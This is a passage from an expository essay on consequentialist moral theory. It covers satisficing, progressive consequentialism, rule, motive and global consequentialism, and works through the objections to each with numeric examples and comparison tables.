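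In his blog post *Satisficing by Effort* (2011), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell accepts Bradley's objection and limits the effort that morality can demand, instead of the results. People must do as much good as they can within that limit. If giving up £1,000 is within the limit but giving up the holiday as well would exceed it, Ada must choose the clinic over the library, but she may take her holiday. She also must not lose the letter, since leaving it alone takes no effort.

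This gets all the cases right, but somebody still has to decide where to set the ceiling. The same act also takes more effort from some people than from others. A miser may find it agonising to part with £1,000 that Ada would hardly miss. If the ceiling is the same for both of them, the miser may keep his money because giving it up is so hard for him.

### Making the world better

Jamieson and Elliot wanted a standard that is lower than doing the best but not arbitrary. They proposed progressive consequentialism, which they first state as the view that an act is right if its consequences improve the world. They think this fits the spirit of Bentham and Mill, and quote Mill's remark that the domain of duty keeps widening in an improving society, as once-rare virtues become common and expected.

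Improvement is a less arbitrary line than 20% or 40%, but an example from Norcross casts doubt on its importance. One god is deciding whether to create a world that is very slightly good (+1) or very slightly bad (−1). Another is deciding between a world worth +1 and a world worth a billion. If you could influence only one of them, you should talk to the second, even though only the first is choosing between a good world and a bad one.

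Progressive consequentialism also shares a fault with satisficing, since it permits the library as well as the clinic because both would be improvements. Jamieson and Elliot therefore add an efficiency requirement that whatever effort people are willing to make, they must do the most good possible with it. Choosing the clinic would be no more demanding, so the aim of avoiding excessive demands doesn't justify permitting the library.

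The improvement has to be measured against some baseline, and Jamieson and Elliot consider four. The table shows each baseline as a difference from the total there would be if Ada kept her money.

| Baseline | What else is true | Baseline value | Options that improve on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world before she acts | A drought elsewhere lowers the total by 95 | 95 | 100 only |
| The world before she acts | A good harvest elsewhere raises it by 95 | −95 | All four |
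| The world if she does nothing | Doing nothing means keeping the money | 0 | 40, 90 and 100 |
| The world if she does not exist | Her own welfare is left out | 0 | 40, 90 and 100 |
| What she would do by inclination | She is generous and would give to the clinic | 90 | 100 only |
| What she would do by inclination | She is a swindler and would cause a loss of 500 | −500 | All four |

The most natural reading of "improve" is that the world is better after the act than before it, but this makes Ada's duties depend on events unrelated to her. After a good harvest she may keep the money, and could even do a little harm. During a drought she has to give up her holiday, and in a worse drought she could not act rightly at all.

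Comparing the result with what would happen if she did nothing avoids this problem. But it is often unclear what counts as doing nothing, and consequentialists usually deny that the difference between acting and not acting matters in itself. The comparison also fails when doing nothing is best. Suppose a hiker is standing on an unstable slope above a village, and any movement will start a landslide, so no action would improve on doing nothing. Jamieson and Elliot think this version of the theory would require her to take the least harmful action, when she should obviously stay where she is.

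They choose the baseline in which the agent does not exist. They imagine a world that keeps all the effects of her past but no longer contains her, and they ignore any effects of her disappearance, such as grief. If the hiker cannot improve on that world, she should do nothing. This baseline also handles Bradley's case. Without Ada, the letter would have arrived and the clinic would have had its 100, so losing the letter makes things worse.

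A kind person can do less good than she naturally would and still pass the test. Suppose Ada's first impulse is to give to the clinic, but she suppresses it and gives to the library, where her gift does less good. She still passes, because the world is better than it would have been without her. Jamieson and Elliot reply that suppressing a good impulse probably takes at least as much effort as following it, so the efficiency requirement rules out Ada's choice. If that reply fails, they would accept that she has done her duty, though it would have been better to do more.

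The last baseline includes what the agent would do by inclination, and it has the opposite fault. In Jamieson and Elliot's examples, Gandhi would have to surpass his own good works, while the fraudulent financier Bernard Madoff would act rightly by showing a little common decency. They consider using a typical person's inclinations instead, but then someone has to decide what is typical, and the view begins to turn into satisficing.

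Jamieson and Elliot's chosen baseline raises a difficulty for universal utilitarians, because Ada's own welfare is part of the total. If she did not exist, the world would seem to lack the happiness in the rest of her life. She would therefore already improve on that world by keeping the money and enjoying herself, as would anyone with a pleasant life who did little harm. They do not commit to a view of what is valuable, and they could leave the agent's own welfare out of the comparison, as in the table. But a universal utilitarian who did so would no longer be counting everyone equally.

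The efficiency requirement is also narrow, because it compares only options that take the same effort. If the clinic required Ada to fill in a form and the library did not, she could give to the library. She may also give £1 to the clinic and keep the rest. Because the baseline includes her past gifts, she has to keep adding to them, but any addition is enough.

The only book-length treatment is Mark Vorobej's *Progressive Consequentialism* (2024), which starts from what he calls the progressive constraint, that people must leave the world in better shape than they found it. According to the book's description, this injunction is familiar from popular culture but "profoundly ambiguous", and Vorobej tries to separate its meanings and work out what the most promising ones imply. The baseline is ambiguous, and so is whether the constraint applies to each act or to a life as a whole. Someone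 who founds a hospital at thirty and does nothing for anybody afterwards has probably left the world better than she found it, though few of her later acts improved it.

### Easier to apply, or only easier to satisfy

These are the verdicts on Ada's four options. Satisficing here requires at least 40. Progressive consequentialism here includes the efficiency requirement and uses the baseline without Ada, which leaves out her own welfare.

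| Option | Universal standard | Scalar | Satisficing | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money (0) | Wrong | Worst | Wrong | Wrong |
| Library (40) | Wrong | 40 better than keeping it | Right | Wrong |
| Clinic (90) | Wrong | 50 better than the library | Right | Right |
| Clinic and holiday (100) | Right | 10 better than the clinic | Right | Right |

Satisficing and progressive consequentialism are clearly easier to satisfy than a duty to do the best. Jamieson and Elliot distinguish the complaint that such a duty demands too much from the worry that tracing the effects of acts across the world and into the future is too hard. They think Simon's idea of satisficing answers the worry about tracing effects, and that philosophers then borrowed it to answer the complaint about excessive demands.

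A less demanding standard can help people who are unsure of the effects of their acts. Suppose Ada knows only that the library would add between 20 and 60 units, the clinic between 70 and 110, and the clinic with her holiday between 60 and 140. She cannot tell which of the last two is better, and so which one the universal standard requires. But she knows that giving to the clinic would improve the world and do more good than giving to the library, so a progressive consequentialist can tell her that it is right. This advantage is limited, because a utilitarian who judges acts by the evidence, and permits any option that no alternative clearly beats, would also let her choose the clinic.

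The advantage of asking for less good disappears when nobody can say whether an act does good on balance. If a donation's expected value lies somewhere between −199 and 201, as in the kind of case Greaves describes, it may or may not improve the world. Ada then cannot tell whether it passes the progressive test, whether it is good enough, or where it belongs on a scalar ranking.

Some of the changes make the theories harder to apply. A satisficer who defines "good enough" as a share of the best has to find the best before she knows where the line is. Under the efficiency requirement, Ada must find the most useful thing anyone could do with £1,000, which is the same problem as before but with a fixed budget. Chappell's ceiling has the same effect for everything below it, and both need a measure of effort. Progressive consequentialists also have to know what would have happened without the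 agent, although Hájek doubts that there are such facts about the long run. Scalar utilitarians have the easiest task, because they can compare the options they have thought of without looking for the best, but the universal standard already included that comparison.

A line between right and wrong may still be useful in practice. Norcross notes that many people find simple commands easier to follow than reasons of varying strength, and he suggests that a society could draw the line wherever doing so has the best results. Suppose a hundred people receive the same bonus as Ada. If their neighbours expect them to give up both the money and their holidays, 20 do so and the others are discouraged and keep everything, for a total gain of 2,000 units. If their neighbours expect only the gift to the clinic, 60 make it, for a total gain of 5,400. This gives the line at 90 a justification that a line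 at some percentage of the best lacked, but the justification comes from the effects of teaching people a rule.

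## Theories that judge rules, motives or everything at once

Teaching people to give their bonus to the clinic may do more good than teaching them to give up their holidays as well. Act utilitarians think this affects only what to teach, and that Ada still acts wrongly if she takes her holiday, because working at the clinic would have added 10 units. Rule consequentialists think the best rule to teach also determines what is right, so they think Ada does nothing wrong. Other consequentialists judge people's motives by their effects, and some judge everything that way, including acts and institutions.

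### Hooker's code

Hooker set out the most discussed version of rule consequentialism in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). On his view, an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it, and the best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it. Hooker measures value by welfare and gives some extra weight to the worst-off, a weighting that a universal utilitarian would leave out. If two codes are equally good, he chooses the one closer to conventional morality, because larger changes tend to have more unexpected effects, which are usually bad.

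Act utilitarians also recommend living by rules, but only the rules that would work best for each person. Hooker tests one code for everybody, which suits the idea that people share a morality and can teach it openly.

For Hooker, accepting a rule means being disposed to follow it, feeling guilty about breaking it, resenting others who break it and believing that all this is justified. A code's value therefore includes people's confidence that others will not rob them, minus the effort of teaching the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* compares a simple code with a demanding one that would produce 5 more units of value once people had accepted it. If teaching the simple code takes 1 unit and teaching the demanding one takes 7, the simple code is better by 1. Hooker counts only the effort of teaching children who have no moral code yet. If he also counted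 the effort of persuading adults, a code that treats women as men's equals would score worse in a sexist society, because adults there would find it hard to accept.

Like Richard Brandt, Hooker sets the overwhelming majority at 90%. If everyone accepted and obeyed the best rules, a code would need no rules about punishment, since teaching such rules would take effort and do no good. The test must therefore leave room for people who reject the code. But Hooker also wants to keep the idea that moral rules are for everyone, so the figure should be close to 100%. Hooker and Fletcher (2008) admit in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* that these considerations do not require exactly 90%.

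Hooker's code also includes the overriding rule about preventing disaster, which would have Ada break her lunch promise to save the stranger's life. The rule can require people to make significant sacrifices over the course of their lives, but not greater ones. He leaves "significant" vague on purpose, because a precise limit would not fit every situation. "Disaster" is also vague, and a loss large enough to justify a lie may not justify injuring an innocent person.

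### A rule about disarming

Suppose many people in a country own guns and could teach their children one of two codes. One requires people to give up their weapons, and the other allows them to keep weapons for defence. The figures show each code's expected value, taking into account the effort of teaching it.

| Code | Everyone accepts it | 90% accept it | Half accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarm | 100 | 70 | −200 |
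| Keep weapons for defence | 60 | 55 | 40 |

When 90% of people accept it, disarming is the better code, so by Hooker's formula it is wrong to keep a gun. But if only half the population accepts the code, the other half can rob those who disarm, and disarming is 240 units worse than its rival. Parfit made this objection to earlier rule consequentialists, who tested codes by supposing that everyone followed them. Universal pacifism would be wonderful, but in the actual world pacifism would leave peaceful people at the mercy of violent ones. Testing codes at 90% makes this mistake less likely but does not rule it out.

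The philosopher Michael Ridge raised a similar problem about moral preaching. Where 90% of people accept good rules, preaching to the rest seems arrogant, so the best code for that society would forbid it. Where only 60% accept them, preaching may be necessary. Hooker and Fletcher reply that the code needs no special rule about preaching, because it already requires people to do good for others and to prevent disasters. Those rules require preaching when it would help enough.

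The same reply works for some gun owners. Someone who needs a gun to stop a massacre may keep it, because preventing the massacre overrides the rule about disarming. But the rule about disasters does not apply if the gun would prevent only a burglary, and Hooker cannot call every loss a disaster without turning his theory into act utilitarianism. To discourage free riders, his rules also do not require restraint towards people who refuse to show it in return. People with armed neighbours could therefore probably keep their guns, which would make the rule about disarming conditional on what others do.

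### Averages, best levels and people who reject the code

Ridge avoids choosing a single level of acceptance by averaging a code's expected value over every level from 0% to 100%. If the three levels in the table were the only ones, disarming would average −10 and keeping weapons for defence about 52, so Ridge would choose the defence code.

Hooker and Fletcher object that one unusual figure can decide the average. In their example, code A is worth 100 at every level of acceptance. Code B is worth 323 if everyone accepts it but −10 if half or almost none do. Over these three levels, B averages 101 and beats A, even if full acceptance could never happen. By their count, comparing three codes at every whole percentage of acceptance takes more than 303 calculations. Ridge thinks people can often skip the arithmetic by seeing that one code is better at almost every level.

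Holly Smith points out in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules* that each generation can influence how many children accept a code, for example by teaching it more or less strictly. It would therefore make sense to compare codes at the level of acceptance where each does best. In the table, both do best when everyone accepts them, so disarming would win by 100 to 60. Parfit required the right code to be best at every level of acceptance, and neither code in the table is. Of the four ways of measuring the codes, two put disarming first, one puts defence first, and Parfit's gives no answer.

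Smith does not endorse her own proposal, because she thinks two problems defeat all such theories. One concerns rules that depend on what others do. Suppose three factories stand beside a river that can absorb the waste of one factory but not of two, and burning waste is more expensive than discharging it. A sensible code would require each owner to burn waste if exactly one of the others is discharging it, and otherwise to discharge. If all three discharge, they all follow the code, since each sees two others discharging, and the river is ruined. If one discharges and two burn, they also all follow the code, and the river stays healthy. So the code has no single value, even when everyone accepts it. Whiff and Poof faced the same difficulty. A rule of cooperating with whoever is willing, like Regan's, would avoid it but would be much harder to teach.

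The other problem is that a code's value at 90% depends on what the remaining 10% do. The 70 in the table might be right if the people who keep their guns are farmers and far too high if they are gangsters. In Smith's example, one of two people accepts a code and the other does not. A strict code requires an act worth 100. A lax code requires an act worth 90, which is also the selfish choice. Existing morality requires an act worth only 10. If the person who rejects the code breaks it openly, disapproval and guilt reduce welfare by 30. If she does what the code requires for selfish reasons, her guilt still reduces welfare by 5.

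| What the person who rejects the code does | Strict code | Lax code |
|---|---|---|
| Acts selfishly | 100 + 90 − 30 = 160 | 90 + 90 − 5 = 175 |
| Follows existing morality | 100 + 10 − 30 = 80 | 90 + 10 − 30 = 70 |

Which code is better depends on what we assume about people who do not accept it, and Smith sees no principled way to choose that assumption.

Some rule consequentialists, including Tim Mulgan, now ask which moral code would be best to teach everyone, knowing that some people will learn it badly and others will ignore it. This means they don't have to choose what percentage of people to assume will accept the code. They still have to predict what the people who ignore it will do, but they can base the prediction on how moral education has worked in the past.

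### Worlds that nobody can bring about

Podgorski, in *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, argues that changing the level of acceptance cannot solve the problem. He imagines devices he calls utility landmines. One will produce endless happiness if 90% of people accept a rule to do a jumping jack every day at noon. Another will destroy the universe if anyone does a jumping jack at noon while fewer than 90% accept the rule. Hardly anyone accepts it. The rule has by far the greatest value at 90% acceptance, so by Hooker's formula Ada ought to do a jumping jack, which would destroy the universe. The rule about disasters does not help, because the happiness device might respond only to a jumping-jack rule with no exceptions.

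Ridge's theory fails in the same way if the happiness device responds to any level above 80%, because the enormous gains at those levels dominate the average. Podgorski poses a dilemma for Parfit's version. If the test of a code includes the effects of Ada's own act in her exact circumstances, any code that requires a less than optimal act does worse than a copy that makes an exception for her, so the theory gives the same verdicts as act utilitarianism. If the test leaves her circumstances out, the theory can require her to destroy the universe.

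According to Podgorski, all these theories judge Ada's act by worlds that differ from hers in more than what she does. She controls one gun, not the habits of 90% of the population. If she disarms, she might not change how many others do, and she might make her family a little less safe, for a loss of 2 units. Neither the 70 in the table nor the −200 shows the effect of her choice alone.

A defender could exclude such devices by testing codes only in normal worlds. Podgorski finds this arbitrary, because the devices only exaggerate effects that exist already. Universal pacifism works like a mild version of such a device, since its large benefits appear only when nearly everyone takes part. The objection also applies outside consequentialism, because some interpretations of Kant's ethics test a principle by imagining that everyone acts on it. *Solving the ideal worlds problem* groups Kantians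 and contractualists with rule consequentialists as holding "pattern-dependent views".

Podgorski accepts that joint efforts can give people reasons, provided the pattern of action exists or would exist if the agent joined in. He rejects Woodard's earlier view that people can have such reasons even when nobody else is cooperating. Woodard later required that the others be willing to cooperate, which largely meets the objection.

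### Collapse and rule worship

An older objection is that rule consequentialism collapses into act utilitarianism. If breaking a particular promise would do more good than keeping it, the rule "keep your promises" would be better with an exception for that case. Adding every such exception to every rule produces a code that is more complicated than act utilitarianism but requires exactly the same acts.

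Hooker's theory avoids this objection because he judges a code by what happens when people accept it, not when they obey it perfectly. Ada counts her own burdens double, so if her code allowed such exceptions, she would use them to break promises she should keep. Her neighbours would also rely on her less. She does more good by keeping all her promises. The best code for people like her therefore has few exceptions, and it sometimes requires an act that is not the best available.

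Podgorski adds that the two theories can differ even if everyone obeys perfectly. Whiff and Poof can both follow act utilitarianism without pushing, but the best rule for the pair requires both to push. The theories also differ when others do not comply, since a rule chosen on the assumption that both will push may require Whiff to push alone.

Rule consequentialists who escape the collapse still face the charge of rule worship, Smart's name for keeping to a rule when breaking it would do more good. The rule about disasters answers the charge only in the worst cases. For example, Ada might be able to break a promise to help a stranger, who would gain 30 units of welfare while the person she promised would lose 10. If 30 units is too little to count as a disaster, Ada has to keep her promise, and total welfare is 20 units lower than if she had broken it. A critic can ask why someone who chose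 the rule for the sake of welfare should accept this.

Hooker denies that a rule consequentialist must care most about producing welfare. She may want above all to act in ways she can defend impartially, and believe that following impartially justified rules is the way to do that. His argument for the theory also does not start from the aim of maximising welfare. He argues that it fits people's considered moral judgements better than rival theories do, and gives those judgements an impartial justification.

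This answer shows that the theory is consistent, but universal utilitarians cannot easily use it. They start from the claims that more welfare makes an outcome better and that people ought to produce the best outcome. If they adopt Hooker's formula, they have to give up the second claim and find another reason why the best code should determine what is right. One possible reason is that morality is a shared practice meant to help people live together. Hooker accepts this description but thinks it also needs support from considered judgements. Universal utilitarians without such a reason can still teach Hooker's code and feel guilty about breaking it, while holding that the best act is sometimes one the code forbids.

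### Motives that lead to wrong acts

In *Motive Utilitarianism*, Adams (1976) considered applying the principle of utility to motives, as act utilitarians apply it to acts and rule utilitarians apply it to types of action and social practices. On this theory, a pattern of motivation is morally better the more welfare results from having it.

Adams's main example is Jack, who is visiting Chartres cathedral for the first time. He loves it so much that he tries to see everything, including carvings he does not much enjoy, and stays far too long. He will miss dinner and have to drive at night, which he hates. Suppose his love of the cathedral gives him 50 units of pleasure and staying too long takes away 8. If he had asked whether each carving was worth his time, he would have left at the right moment but had only 20 units of pleasure.

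| Jack's motive | When he leaves | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Love of the cathedral | Too late | 42 |
| Love of the cathedral | On time | 50 |
| Making the best use of his time | On time | 20 |

Suppose nobody who loved the cathedral as Jack does would leave on time. Love of the cathedral is then the better motive under motive utilitarianism, since 42 is more than 20. Yet staying late is wrong under act utilitarianism, because he could have left on time. Clare faced a similar conflict when she helped her child instead of a stranger, but she was favouring someone she loved. Jack's choice mainly affects himself, so the conflict between good motives and right acts does not depend on partiality.

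Adams also argues that motive utilitarianism does not follow from act utilitarianism. An act utilitarian can judge Jack's attempts to acquire a motive, because attempts are acts. But the best motives to have may not be the best ones to try to acquire. If Jack had set out to love the cathedral because it would be good for him, he might have spent the visit checking whether he loved it. Adams concludes that the two are incompatible as moral theories and, with some qualifications, views motive utilitarianism unfavourably.

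### Judging everything by its consequences

Global consequentialists assess acts, rules, motives, institutions and much else by their effects. The philosophers Philip Pettit and Michael Smith proposed and named the view in a 2000 article. Kagan defends a similar view, assessing each thing directly by comparing its consequences with those of its alternatives. Hooker, by contrast, assesses only rules directly, and then judges acts by the rules. The philosopher Elliott Thornley notes that on the most sweeping version of global consequentialism, even climates and eye colours are right or wrong. A more moderate version covers only things such as motives and decision methods.

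Global consequentialism differs only slightly from Bales's view, which distinguishes a standard from a decision method. Bales held that people should use whichever decision method works best. A global consequentialist adds that the method itself is right or wrong, in the same sense as an act. Ord (2008) develops this idea in *How To Be a Consequentialist About Everything*, and his thesis, *Beyond action*, applies it to character, which people usually associate with virtue ethics.

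Some critics think the view is inconsistent because it implies that Jack ought to have the love that makes him stay and also that he ought to leave. Greaves (2020) defends the view against this objection in *Global consequentialism*. In Jack's case, the two verdicts compare different things. Love of the cathedral is better than its alternative by 42 to 20, and, for someone who has that love, leaving on time is better than staying by 50 to 42. Both verdicts can be true, just as Professor Procrastinate ought to decline the paper even though agreeing and writing the comments would be better. But someone like Jack might reasonably ask for a single answer.

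One answer is global consequentialism, which Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, describes as supporting the best feasible combination of acts, rules, motives and so on. If Jack cannot both love the cathedral and leave on time, the best combination includes staying late, and he has nothing to regret. The drawback is that an act can be right even though he could have done a better one, which universal utilitarians who judge acts one at a time deny.

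Pettit himself prefers to judge choices directly but to count more of their consequences. When a friend helps you out of concern for you, you receive friendship as well as help, and he thinks both count towards the value of the act. Suppose Clare can give 10 units of benefit to her child or 30 to a stranger. If the love she shows by helping her child is worth another 25, helping him is worth 35, so she acts rightly. This reduces the conflict between right acts and good motives but does not remove it, since showing love for a cathedral does not make Jack's last hour there worthwhile.

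Global consequentialism is no less demanding than the universal standard, because it judges acts in the same way. It also requires more predictions, one set for each kind of thing it judges. Anyone who judges a public rule by its effects has to say how many people will accept the rule. A global consequentialist can use the number she actually expects, which avoids Podgorski's distant worlds, but her verdict on the rule may then change whenever that number does.

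The table compares the main consequentialist theories. The compliance figure is the share of people assumed to accept the rule or principle in the test.

| Theory | What it ranks | What people need to predict | Compliance assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal standard | Acts | Effects of every available act | None; others do whatever they will do |
| Scalar utilitarianism | Acts, with no line between right and wrong | Effects of the acts under comparison | None |
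| Satisficing consequentialism | Acts, with a line at "good enough" | Effects of the acts and, on some versions, the best result available | None |
| Progressive consequentialism | Acts, with a line at improvement | Effects of the acts and what would happen without the agent | None |
| Regan's cooperative utilitarianism | Joint plans | Who is willing to cooperate, and what everyone else will do | Only by those who are willing |
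| Hooker's rule consequentialism | Codes of rules | Effects of teaching and accepting each code, and what people who reject it will do | About 90% |
| Ridge's version | Codes of rules | The same, at every level of acceptance | Every level from 0% to 100%, averaged |
| Smith's optimum-rate version | Codes of rules | The same, and the level at which each code does best | Whichever level suits the code |
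| Motive utilitarianism | Patterns of motivation | Effects of having each motive, including the acts it leads to | None |
| Global consequentialism | Acts, rules, motives and institutions, each directly | Effects of each of these | For rules, the level people actually expect |
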